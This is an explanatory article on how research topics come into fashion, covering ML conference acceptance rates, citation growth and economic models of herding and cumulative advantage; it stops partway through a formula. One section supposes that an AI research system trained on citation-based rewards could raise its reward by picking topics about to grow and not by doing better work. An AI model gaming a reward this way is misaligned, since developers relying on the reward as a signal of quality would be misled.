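# Topic fashion and herding in research recognition

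## What it means for a research topic to be in fashion

A research topic is in fashion when many researchers are working on it, more are joining them, and papers on it tend to receive more recognition than other papers in the field. Recognition is the credit a research community gives a paper through citations, reviewers' scores, acceptance by conferences and journals, and awards. Economists and sociologists have long studied how scientists choose their topics and what they gain from those choices, and machine learning researchers have recently begun to study their own conferences in the same way.

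Suppose two groups submit equally good papers to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. One paper is about test-time scaling, which means letting a language model compute for longer before it replies, to get better answers. The other is about transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained for one task on another. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR accepted 55.9% of the 34 papers on test-time scaling that year and 25.0% of the 92 on transfer learning. A year later, researchers submitted 323 papers on test-time scaling and only 76 on transfer learning. These two topics are an extreme pair. The average acceptance rate in 2025 was 40.5% across ten fast-growing new topics, 27.5% across ten established topics that were shrinking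 or barely growing, and 32.2% for the whole conference.

The paper on test-time scaling will probably collect more citations as well. Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, compared papers from 2015 by their topic growth ratio, which is the number of papers on a topic in 2016–2018 divided by the number in 2013–2015. A ratio of 2 means the number of papers doubled. In all eight disciplines, papers on faster-growing topics had more citations. For papers in the middle of the citation range, an increase of 1 in the ratio was associated with about 2.5 to 13 more citations, depending on the discipline. They excluded conference papers, where most machine learning research appears, so the effect may differ in size there.

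These figures are averages over whatever people submitted or published, so they do not show what happens to equally good papers. Equal quality was an assumption in the example.

### How a machine learning paper earns recognition

Authors commonly begin by posting a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed, which other researchers can read and cite immediately. They then submit the paper to a conference, where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote it. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, allows preprints that carry the authors' names. It tells reviewers not to search for them, but a reviewer who comes across one may still review the paper. ICLR, another large conference, recommends that reviewers ignore any preprint they have seen. That may be hard on a busy topic, because reviewers who follow it will often have seen the paper already and perhaps heard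 what others think of it.

At ICLR, reviewers first bid for the papers they want to review. They write reviews and give scores, the authors reply and may revise, and the reviewers then make a final recommendation to the area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers. The area chair can call a meeting with the reviewers to discuss borderline papers. Senior area chairs, who rank above area chairs, are responsible for keeping decisions consistent and settling borderline cases. On the official score scale, reproduced in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), a 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 means marginally above it, so a single point from one reviewer can matter a good deal.

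ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for that year's conference and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, who averaged a little over four reviews each. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the submissions, or about 39% of the 13,763 papers that stayed in the process until a decision.

A paper's topic can affect its chances of acceptance at two points: when reviewers score it and when the area chair turns those scores into a decision. Reviewers mostly work in or near the topics they review, so each topic has its own pool of reviewers, and one pool may score more generously than another. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers told area chairs that their judgement largely determines the programme, and planned forums where area chairs would define standards for their own subcommunities. Xu and colleagues found that ICLR papers with the same average score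 have different chances of acceptance depending on their topic.

Citations come later and from a much larger group, since anyone who writes a related paper can choose whether to cite the work. Scholars disagree about what citation counts measure. The normative view is that authors cite work because it is good. Social constructivists argue that citation depends heavily on circumstances outside the content, such as the prestige of the journal or how many people know the authors.

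### Quality, importance, popularity and herding

Quality is how correct, informative and useful a paper is, regardless of how much attention it gets. Importance is how much solving the paper's problem would matter. A paper can easily be high in one and low in the other, as when a mathematician writes a flawless proof about a question whose answer would change nothing, or a hurried team writes a poor paper about a serious danger. Conferences divide the two a little differently. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers under "quality" whether a submission is technically sound and its claims well supported, and asks separately under "significance" whether others will use the work.

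A topic's popularity is the number of researchers working on it at a given time, usually estimated from the number of papers. A popular topic need not be in fashion. In 2026 ICLR received 444 papers on graph neural networks (models for data in the form of networks, such as molecules or road maps) and 323 on test-time scaling. But the number of papers on graph neural networks had grown by 7% in a year, while the number on test-time scaling had grown by 850%. ICLR accepted 19.8% of the graph neural network papers and 37.5% of the test-time scaling papers.

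This definition of fashion does not specify a cause. One possible cause is herding, which means choosing a topic, or a verdict on a paper, because others have chosen it, beyond what one's own information supports. Suppose fifty researchers separately try a new training method on their own data, it works for nearly all of them, and they all start writing about it. None of them has herded, because each has good evidence for choosing the topic. A fifty-first researcher whose own trial failed would be herding if they moved to the topic anyway, reasoning that fifty people cannot be wrong. This may even be sensible, because other people's choices do carry information. It becomes a problem when many people reason this way, because the topic then keeps attracting researchers without any new evidence to support it.

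Researchers who copy each other and researchers who react separately to the same event look alike from outside. Finance researchers had this problem earlier, when they found investors trading in clusters and took this for herd behaviour. According to a 2015 summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a cluster may also be a common reaction to a public announcement, which economists call "spurious" herding. In machine learning, the announcement might be the release of a powerful new model that anyone can download. Thousands of researchers could start working with it in the same month without copying each other.

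### Why might a hot topic have an advantage?

The simplest explanation for why papers on a growing topic are cited more is that there are more later papers to cite them. Suppose that 100 papers on a topic appear one year and another 100 the next, and that each new paper cites ten from the year before. The older papers then receive ten citations each on average. If 300 papers appear in the second year instead, the average rises to thirty, even though the older papers are no better. Sjögårde and Didegah make this point about early adopters in particular. A few of the first papers on a new topic may deserve their citations because they created it, but more ordinary papers from the same months also benefit from the topic's growth.

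A larger pool of citers can only indirectly explain why conferences accept more papers on some topics, because reviewers decide before most citations arrive. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether other people are likely to use a paper's ideas or build on them, which is more often true of papers on growing topics. A reviewer who follows the instructions will therefore favour growing topics somewhat, even without bias.

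Papers on hot topics may also be better. Able researchers can switch topics quickly, and they have reason to go where a recent breakthrough has made good results easier to get. Growth could equally lower the average quality of papers by bringing in newcomers who know the topic less well and submit weaker work. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may change as a topic ages.

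Some topics grow because their problems are important, and a reviewer who gives papers on them the benefit of the doubt is arguably doing what a reviewer should. But reviewers can't measure importance directly, so they tend to judge it by demand. In its guidance on negative results (papers showing that something does not work), NeurIPS says that a result about something few people would need or want is not significant. That is reasonable advice for a conference that has to interest its audience, but it disadvantages work on very important problems that few people have noticed yet.

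The remaining explanation is bias or imitation by the judges. Reviewers may be lenient towards papers on their own topic, or may treat excitement about a topic as a reason to approve a paper they are unsure about. Authors may cite a paper mainly because they have seen others cite it, so recognition attracts more recognition, a process known as cumulative advantage. A milder version arises because reviewers judge novelty against the other papers they see, as Xu and colleagues note, and those papers differ between fast-moving and mature areas.

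All of these can be true of the same topic, and they can reinforce one another. If reviewers are slightly too lenient with papers on a topic, strong authors will notice and move to it, and after a year or two its papers may really be better. Anyone who measured only the later papers would then think the reviewers' bias was justified, even though it wasn't at first.

### The problem of unobserved quality

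To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would ideally compare papers of equal quality on topics of different popularity, but nobody can observe quality directly. The records contain only forms of recognition, and using one to check another, such as citations to check acceptance, can mislead if topic growth raises both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two papers with the same score may differ in quality, and that they cannot tell from their data which is better. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a review of the wider literature, lists the causal mechanisms that connect topics with rewards among the open gaps in research.

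One option is to use a judge of quality who is less exposed to fashion. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) uses rankings by authors who submitted several papers and ordered them from best to worst. Comparing papers by the same person holds the research area roughly fixed. In one period of the study, the high-ranked papers averaged 1.62 citations, more than twice the average for the low-ranked ones. High-ranked papers also averaged more citations among papers with similar review scores, so citations seem to carry some information about quality that reviewers miss. However, an author may still have one paper on a hot topic and another on a quiet one, and may rank the first higher because of its topic.

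Another approach is to look at papers near the acceptance threshold, where a small bias would be enough to change the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) does this with 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, choosing ICLR because it publishes the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts. If reviewers hold one group of papers to a higher bar than another, the papers they reject from that group should on average be better, and some of them should go on to do well. Checking this requires data on rejected papers. Even within the band around the threshold that the study uses, the chance of acceptance rises from about 12% at the lower edge to 86% at the upper.

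This kind of test can mislead when applied to fashion, because the natural measure of a rejected paper's later success is its citation count. A paper on a growing topic will collect more citations whatever its merits, so reviewers would appear to have been too harsh on hot topics even if they had been too kind.

The cleanest evidence would come from a change in popularity unrelated to the merits of the papers. An experimenter cannot move a paper to another topic and leave it otherwise the same, but can change how popular judges believe something is. Outside the laboratory, an accident or an outside decision sometimes brings sudden attention to one topic and not to a similar one. The order of events also helps, but only to a limited extent. Sjögårde and Didegah measured a topic's growth after publication, which an excellent paper can itself cause.

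### Recognition as a training reward

The same uncertainty now matters for how developers train AI systems to do research. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A computer can calculate the reward automatically for a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests to pass. For less definite goals, such as being helpful, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score the outputs.

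A computer can check a proof or run a program, but no automatic test can determine whether a research question was worth asking. Human judges are expensive, and each judgment reflects only one person's taste. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, therefore propose using citations as the research community's judgment and train a reward model on them. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. Citation data is plentiful, since millions of papers already have citation counts and the supply keeps growing. But the total does not measure quality or importance separately.

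A recognition reward is a reward built from citations, review scores, acceptance, or predictions of these. A system trained on it would learn to produce whatever earns recognition. If that is mostly quality, the system should become a better researcher, but if much of it is topic growth, the system can raise its reward by choosing topics that are about to grow.

The question matters somewhat for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to find out when they do not. Some of its problems may be neglected, meaning that they get little research effort relative to their importance. A paper on a neglected problem has few potential citers and few reviewers who work on the same topic.

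## Economic and philosophical models of crowding into topics

Mathematical models avoid the problem of unobserved quality because the modeller assigns each paper's quality. The modeller can then work out when researchers who want to learn from each other, protect their reputations or collect credit will choose a topic for reasons other than quality. Economists and philosophers have built many such models. Researchers crowd into topics in some of them and spread out in others, depending on a small number of assumptions.

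### Copying other people's choices

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can make mistakes by copying each other. In both models, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew. An information cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, works through the simplest version, which has only two options.

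Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to move to a new topic, which is equally likely to be promising or a dead end. Each researcher runs a private pilot experiment that gives the right answer with probability p = 0.7. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

Asha chooses first and knows only her own pilot's result, so she moves if it succeeded and stays away if it failed. If she moves, Ben can infer that her pilot succeeded. He then moves too if his own pilot succeeded. If his failed, the two results cancel out and he flips a coin.

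Carla sees that both have moved. She knows that Asha's pilot succeeded and thinks that Ben's probably did too, although it may have failed and he may have moved because of a coin toss. Judging from their choices alone, the topic has about a 75% chance of being promising. If Carla's own pilot fails, the chance drops to about 57%, which is still better than even, so she moves whatever her pilot's result and is now in a cascade. Dmitri can't learn anything about her pilot from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

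If Asha and Ben had made different choices, these would have cancelled out and Carla would have started afresh. So we can take people in pairs. When the topic is promising, both members of a pair move with probability p(1+p)/2: Asha's pilot must succeed, and Ben's must either succeed or fail and be followed by a lucky coin toss. By the same reasoning, both wrongly stay away with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. Otherwise they split and the process restarts with the next pair. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

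(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

At p = 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 25%. A researcher who relied only on their own pilot would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching what everyone else chooses reduces the error by only about five percentage points. If researchers could also see each other's pilot results, the error would shrink towards zero. Cascades start quickly, with the first two researchers setting one off in 79% of cases. After ten researchers, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%.

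In a cascade, the ninety-eight researchers who came after Ben have added no evidence for the topic, though a hundred people working on it may look like strong evidence. Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If someone publishes a single failed pilot, no more accurate than anyone else's, belief in the topic falls from 75% to 57%, and the next researcher's own pilot can again affect their choice. Even the possibility that the better option has changed can break a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5% chance of such a change after the hundredth person, but the crowd ends up switching a little over 9% of the time.

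The order in which people choose also matters. If everyone knows that the first person's information is slightly better than their own, they all copy that person immediately, and the whole community relies on one person's information. A famous laboratory could unintentionally have this effect on a new topic. The judges of the ancient Hebrew high court avoided the problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

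Banerjee's model is closer to a choice among thousands of possible topics. Only one option is right, some people have no information, and those who have some cannot tell whether it is perfect or worthless. Choosing an option close to the right one brings no reward in the model, although in research it usually brings some. People in the model therefore do better to copy someone who may be exactly right than to choose a nearby option.

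### Results and crowding costs

Experimenters have tested cascades in the laboratory, but researchers choosing a topic, unlike people in the model, see results as well as choices, so a run of disappointing papers can end a cascade that would otherwise have continued. But they can see results only for topics that someone has tried. Suppose approach A is known to be worth 1 to anyone who uses it, while an untried approach B is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. No individual wants to gamble on B, although a single trial would inform everyone who came afterwards. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a community in this situation can settle on A permanently and never learn that B was better. A neglected topic could stay neglected for the same reason, even if everyone had accurate information about the popular one.

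In the basic model, a topic is as rewarding for the thousandth person as for the first, but in research, latecomers often find that others have taken the easy results. The survey includes a version with a penalty for crowding, in which the right option is worth 1, minus 0.1 for each earlier person who chose it. People become nearly certain which option is right, yet once it is ten people ahead, the next person chooses the other one, and the choices alternate from then on. If the penalty instead depends on the share of people who chose an option, it has an upper limit, and a small penalty of this kind doesn't prevent the usual cascade.

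If each earlier person who chose an option also makes it even slightly more rewarding, Ben copies Asha when his pilot disagrees with her choice, instead of flipping a coin, and everyone after him copies her too. The same thing happens if pilots cost anything to run, because a single pilot could never give Ben enough reason to overrule Asha, so he doesn't pay for one.

### Reputational herding

Researchers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this motive in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) with managers who choose investments in turn. Some managers are able and receive useful information, while others receive only noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is which. Able managers tend to receive the same information because they all observe the same truth, whereas noise differs from person to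 person. An employer who sees two managers agree therefore takes this as a sign that both are able.

If two managers agree and the investment fails, their employer may put it down to bad luck that would have misled any able person. A manager who fails alone looks incompetent. A manager who chooses later may therefore copy an earlier one despite judging the investment to be bad, which someone in a cascade would not do. The argument depends on able people making the same mistakes, because otherwise agreeing on a failed investment would be no excuse.

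Something similar could happen in peer review, where an area chair also has to judge reviewers without knowing how good the papers really are. A reviewer who is alone in praising a paper on an obscure topic runs a much greater risk of looking like a poor judge than one who praises a weak paper that everyone else liked.

### Choosing a topic for its future citers

Researchers who want citations have a more direct reason to join a crowd, because a crowd writes more papers that could cite theirs. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) models this with two topics, X and Y. Researchers know how good a paper they would write on each, and more of them are better at X. "Good" means socially valuable, which combines quality and importance. Some researchers, whom Olszewski calls partisans, always write on the topic where their paper would be better. The others are strategic and write on whichever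 topic will bring more citations.

A paper's expected citations are its quality multiplied by the share of later researchers who work on its topic. If 60% of them work on topic X and 40% on topic Y, a strategic researcher chooses X whenever 0.6 times the quality of their X paper exceeds 0.4 times the quality of their Y paper. Society would do best if every researcher behaved like a partisan.

In one of Olszewski's examples, two thirds of researchers are better at X and half of all researchers are strategic. If everyone wrote on the topic they were better at, X would have twice as many potential citers as Y. A strategic researcher would then gain by switching from Y to X unless their Y paper would be at least twice as good. As people switch, X grows, which makes switching worthwhile for others. In equilibrium, 75% of researchers write on X instead of the efficient 67%. X then has three times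 as many potential citers as Y, and a strategic researcher stays on Y only if their paper there would be more than three times as good. Half of the strategic researchers who are better at Y end up writing on X. If all researchers were strategic, no one would write on Y.

The total loss of quality in this example is only a few per cent, because many of those who switch are nearly as good at X. Olszewski claims that the inefficiency is likely to be larger in fields where talent is uniform across topics, and proves that more researchers switch in such fields, because they give up little by doing so. But each switch also lowers quality less, so the total loss can be larger or smaller. In a variant of the same example, it first rises and then falls as talent becomes more uniform.

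Strategic researchers care about how many people will work on a topic later, so they also switch to it early. When they expect a breakthrough, for instance because a large new dataset is coming, they start writing on the topic immediately. If switching lowers the quality of their work only slightly, more papers may appear when they first expect the breakthrough than when it arrives.

### Staying after bad news

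In the model in *Academic Bubbles*, a set of conference slides by Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), researchers can look for a new topic, which earns no citations, or work on an active one, which earns citations whether or not the topic turns out to matter. If citations and status count for enough in their careers, they keep working on a topic after bad news about its value, until there is nothing left to do on it. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble. Researchers with no career reward for citations would abandon the topic after the same news.

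When research is costly enough, the best contract available to universities may still reward citations, even though this leads to some bubbles. If universities paid researchers only when a topic finally proved its worth, researchers would bear a lot of risk and would be tempted to leave the work to others. In some cases nobody would do any research. Rewarding citations gives researchers a kind of insurance against that risk.

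Lowery and colleagues compare their model with 857,025 papers on human genes from 1980 to 2018, treating each gene as a topic. To measure a gene's importance separately from its popularity, they count the diseases linked to it in genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome rather than starting from genes that scientists already favour. After allowing for the gene's importance, the journal and year, the type of disease and the lead researcher, papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year. The average for all papers was 2.85 a year. Senior researchers, who presumably need citations less, worked on less crowded genes, as did researchers at the US National Institutes of Health's own laboratories.

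They also use the fact that scientists study human genes more when those genes have a close counterpart in mice. This comparison gives a penalty of roughly 7 to 11 citations for papers on understudied genes. That is so much larger than 0.2 that mouse counterparts probably affect citations in other ways too, perhaps by allowing better experiments.

Olszewski's model would also predict the citation penalty. These comparisons do not test the bubble model's distinctive prediction that researchers stay on a topic after bad news. Lowery and colleagues plan to look next at how researchers respond when a new association study comes out.

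### Recognition for opening new fields

Wanting citations can also draw researchers away from established fields. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2007), in *Research Cycles*, model researchers who divide their time between improving existing fields and opening new ones. The value of a paper in an existing field to its author is

ω − β ln(n₀/n̄) + θ ln(n₁/n₀).

Here ω is the field's initial potential and n̄ is the stock of papers it starts with. The stock reaches n₀ by the end of the author's period and n₁ by the end of the next. β measures how quickly good ideas run out, and θ measures how much the author cares about citations. The last term depends only on how fast the field grows after the paper appears, so a paper of a given intrinsic value brings its author more recognition in a growing field.

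Opening a field takes more work than adding to one, and nobody knows a field's potential until someone has opened it. Research can then go in cycles. A burst of new fields attracts so much follow-up work in the next period that few or no researchers open others until ideas in the existing fields begin to run out. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul prove that a stronger desire for citations makes these cycles less likely and raises the steady rate at which new fields open. This is because pioneers gain recognition from everyone who later develops their field, while late contributors to an old field have few successors to cite them.

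The model assumes that once new fields are opening, all work on older fields stops in the next period, so a contributor to an old field has no successors. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul make this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but it accounts for much of the result. If old fields kept growing for years alongside new ones, latecomers would receive citations too, and the advantage of opening a field would be smaller.

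Even within the model, a different kind of fad can arise if researchers want citations strongly enough. They open new fields because they expect this to bring many citations, and the expectation comes true because their successors develop the best of those fields. Other expectations could have come true equally well. But with no reward for citations, researchers would undervalue new fields, because they ignore the benefit to later generations. Some level of θ corrects this exactly, and that level is higher the more society cares about the future.

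*Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) finds that citations can produce either too few new fields or too many. In the model, scientists choose projects one at a time, and each field begins with a founding project that leads to several branches of follow-up work. A new field is a gamble with an average value of zero, while the next project in a field already known to be good has a positive expected value. Scientists who simply want to do the most valuable project available will therefore crowd into the known field, even if they don't copy each other or care about citations. Society might prefer the gamble, because everyone can move to the new field if it is better and ignore it if it is worse.

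Citations encourage scientists to open new fields, but not necessarily when doing so benefits society. The founder of a field receives citations from every branch, while a scientist who joins later receives them only from subsequent work on the same branch. In the simplest version, where all projects in a field are equally valuable, citation-seekers open a new field only if its chance of beating the best existing field exceeds one divided by the number of branches. Suppose that a new field's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that projects in the best existing field are worth 0.5. A new field then has a 25% chance of being better, so citation-seekers will try one if fields have more than four branches. Society loses an average of 0.5 now by trying one and gains an average of 0.0625 in each later period, so trying one is worthwhile if more than eight periods remain.

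Citation-seekers open too few fields when each field has three branches and fifty periods remain, and too many when each has ten branches and five periods remain. This is because they decide based on how many branches a field has, whereas the benefit to society depends on how long people will use it. Referees could make matters worse, because a founding paper cites no earlier work, so a referee who wants citations gains nothing by approving it.

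### The priority rule

Some philosophers of science have been more optimistic about credit, partly because they studied prizes instead of citations. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who compete for credit may divide themselves among approaches better than scientists who care only about the truth.

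Suppose ten researchers want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and a 59% chance if nine do. Method B has a 10% chance if one person uses it. Researchers who only want to use the best method will all choose A. Someone who wants the prize for solving the problem has a 6% chance of winning it as one of ten people on A. That person would have about a 10% chance alone on B, leaving aside cases where both methods succeed. So one researcher moves to B. If the methods succeed or fail independently, this raises the chance that somebody solves the problem from 60% to about 63%.

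Competition doesn't always produce the best division of researchers. If B had only a 4% chance of success, it would still help the community for one person to try it, because the tenth researcher adds just one percentage point to A's chance of success. But nobody seeking the prize would give up a 6% chance of winning it for a 4% chance. Prize-seekers choose based on their share of the likely credit, which can be larger than what they add to the community's chance of success.

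Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explained why science in particular might follow the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery. A second discovery usually brings society little extra benefit. Strevens argued that in such cases the rule is especially good at dividing researchers among competing programmes.

Both arguments are about the choice between methods for reaching a goal that scientists already agree is worthwhile. They show how credit could draw someone to an unpopular method, but not to an unpopular problem. If solving a fashionable problem brings a much larger prize, scientists will move to that problem under the priority rule until the competition cancels out the advantage.

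### When slower communication helps

In most cascade models, sharing more evidence helps. Kevin Zollman found an exception in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), which simulates scientists who choose repeatedly between two methods. They use whichever method they think is better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early trials can persuade the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, some scientists don't see the misleading results and keep using the better method. The community takes longer to agree but settles on the better method more often.

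Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and it returned only in the 1980s. Diversity can also last too long, because scientists who are both poorly connected and very stubborn may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varied the parameters of these simulations and found that having fewer connections helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the methods are almost equally good and each scientist has little data.

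Mandler reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When groups cannot build on each other's work, a group whose own fields have failed has to open a new one. Once groups can communicate, it can join another group's moderately successful field instead, so fewer new fields appear at first, and total value may fall. In Mandler's example from particle physics, many physicists had dropped quantum field theory by the late 1960s for a fashionable alternative, the bootstrap model. A fairly isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became central to the standard model. The example favours Mandler's argument, since historians have less reason to write about isolated groups whose ideas failed.

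### Rivals and citers

Whether recognition draws researchers to the same topic or spreads them out depends largely on whether each additional researcher on a topic increases or reduces the recognition others receive. Researchers in Kitcher's model compete for a fixed prize, which gives them a reason to choose different topics, while those in Olszewski's model might cite each other, which gives them a reason to choose the same one. In practice, researchers on the same topic are both rivals and potential citers, because this year's authors compete with each other for citations from next year's authors.

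Olszewski's model leaves out this competition. In it, a paper on X receives citations from later papers on X at a rate that depends only on its quality, however many other papers they could cite, so papers on popular topics must have longer reference lists. Suppose instead that every paper cites exactly ten earlier papers on its own topic. If 75% of papers are on X every year, they make 75% of the citations but also divide them among 75% of the papers. The average paper on either topic then receives ten citations, and X loses its advantage. Olszewski accepts that dividing each citation by the length of the citing paper's reference list would remove the inefficiency from the model, and leaves open whether papers on fashionable topics have longer lists.

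If reference lists have a fixed length, extra citations come from a topic's growth, not its size. Researchers who wanted citations would therefore try to join a topic just before it grew, and would have no special reason to join a large topic that had stopped growing.

How many researchers would switch to a growing topic depends on how much quality they lose by switching and how well they can predict growth. It also depends on whether employers and prize committees compare papers only with others on the same topic. If they did, a topic's popularity would bring no advantage, but Olszewski doubts that anyone could define topics precisely enough to do this.

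Crowding deters researchers only to the extent that it harms them personally, for example by lowering their chance of being first. Much of the harm falls on the research community, which gains little from a tenth group whose results the other nine would soon have found anyway. If later authors cite all ten groups, the tenth has no reason to choose another topic.

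## Models of how citations accumulate

In Olszewski's model, the better of two papers on the same topic always receives more citations. In practice, a few papers receive a large share of the citations on a topic, and they may not be better by the same margin. Some of this inequality may come from cumulative advantage, in which citations attract further citations. In the simplest models of this process, citation counts become very unequal even among papers of equal quality.

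### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton first described such a process for people. In the early 1960s, Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have plenty receive more and those with little lose even that.

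Merton saw the effect mainly in two situations. When scientists of unequal fame write a paper together, readers remember the famous name and assume the idea came from that person's laboratory. When they make the same discovery separately, the famous one usually gets the credit. The quality of the work is roughly equal in both situations, because the co-authors share one paper and the rivals have found the same thing. The evidence is personal recollection, but the laureates had little reason to invent a bias that now worked in their favour. One physicist remembered being irritated when a famous colleague got the credit for something obvious that both had worked out, and admitted to probably getting credit now for other people's ideas.

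Some laureates kept their names off joint papers to protect their junior colleagues, but perhaps nobody would then read those papers. Merton mentions a finding that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Because there is so much to choose from, a famous name helps a paper get noticed. The Matthew effect can therefore be unfair to individual scientists and still help new results spread.

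### Price's model

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, applied the same idea to papers. He assumed that a paper with many citations is more likely to receive another than a paper with few. A paper that nobody cites does not lose anything, unlike the have-nots in Matthew's verse.

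In the general form of the model, papers on a topic appear one after another, and each cites m earlier ones on average. The chance that a new paper cites a particular earlier paper is proportional to k + a, where k is the number of citations the earlier paper already has and a is a positive constant. If a were zero, a new paper would start with no citations and never get any. Price set a to 1, in effect counting a paper's own publication as its first citation. Physicists later proposed the same mechanism independently and called it preferential attachment.

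Once a topic has many papers, the share of papers with exactly k citations follows a power law. For large k, it is proportional to k^(−α), where

α = 2 + a/m.

If a and m are equal, α is 3, and among highly cited papers, those with twice as many citations are about eight times rarer. Price tested the theory on citation indexes, which list the citations made in a given period. The theory implied an exponent of about 3 for a one-year index and closer to 2 for a five-year index, and Price measured 3.2 and 2.1, respectively.

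Price thought cumulative advantage was only part of the explanation. Price estimated that a paper needed about 14 citations before it could expect one more each year, so this process was too slow to account for its first few citations. Price supposed that colleagues judge a paper soon after it appears, and that their judgment produces an initial pulse of citations, which usually determines the paper's later history. Price took the size of this pulse as a measure of quality, but a paper on a busy topic could start with a larger pulse without being any better.

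### The first-mover advantage

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out what Price's model implies about timing. Suppose that a and m are both 10. When a topic has n papers, they have about 10 citations each on average, so their values of k + 10 add up to about 20n. The next paper contains 10 references, so an earlier paper with k citations can expect to gain

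10(k + 10)/(20n) = (k + 10)/(2n).

This means that k + 10 grows in proportion to the square root of the number of papers on the topic. It equals 10 when a paper first appears. If t is the fraction of the topic's papers that had appeared by then, the paper's expected number of citations is

10(t^(−1/2) − 1).

On a topic with 10,000 papers, the expected number of citations is 90 for the 100th paper (t = 0.01) and about 4 for the 5,000th (t = 0.5). The first tenth of the papers receive just over half of all citations. The model does not include the papers' content, so early papers receive extra citations only because they are early. This is called the first-mover advantage.

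Later papers don't catch up. If the topic grows to 40,000 papers, the expected number of citations is 190 for the 100th paper and about 18 for the 5,000th, so the gap between them doubles. The model measures time in papers instead of years, so if people stop writing about the topic, its papers receive no more citations. Newman suggests, half seriously, that a scientist who wants to be famous should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field rather than an outstanding one in this year's. The model doesn't fully support that advice, because it doesn't include differences in quality between papers.

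Newman compared the model with 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008. After choosing the two parameters to fit the overall distribution of citations, Newman used the same values to predict how citations would depend on order of publication. The predictions agreed well with the data. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08. With Newman's parameters, the formula gives about 22 for the second tenth and 0.3 for the last.

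Newman collected these papers by starting with five early, well-cited works and adding the physics papers that cited them, so a few early papers were bound to have many citations. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the first tenth of the papers would still have averaged about 80 citations without the two most cited, which had about 2,600 each.

The effect was about as large among papers on strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter studied in particle physics, although a later group of papers also did unusually well. Newman found no first-mover effect among papers on adult neural stem cells, probably because they belonged to an older literature on neural stem cells in general, so even the first of them had plenty of competition. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a topic without the effect was never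 a separate field. It also suggests that the first-mover advantage may be weak on many fashionable topics in machine learning, where papers can cite a large existing literature.

Even in network theory, more late papers became highly cited than the model allows. Newman picked out papers with many more citations than others of about the same date and checked them five years later. *Prediction of highly cited papers* (Newman, 2013) reports that the top fifty had gained a median of 238 citations, while random sets of fifty papers with the same total of earlier citations had gained a median of about 16. This comparison overstates how well the method predicts citations, because a random set can reach the same total with a few very highly cited papers and many rarely cited ones, which keeps its median low.

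Over five years, the typical paper in Newman's top fifty grew to 5.24 times its earlier citation count, compared with 2 times for the typical paper in the whole collection and 2.48 times for the fifty papers that had started with the most citations. The papers in Newman's top fifty therefore had some advantage besides their age and the citations they already had.

### Adding fitness and ageing

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, include such an advantage by giving each paper its own fitness. In their model, a paper's chance of receiving another citation is proportional to its fitness, multiplied by its citations so far and by an ageing factor that eventually declines as its ideas lose their novelty. Its expected citations over all future years are then

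m(e^λ − 1),

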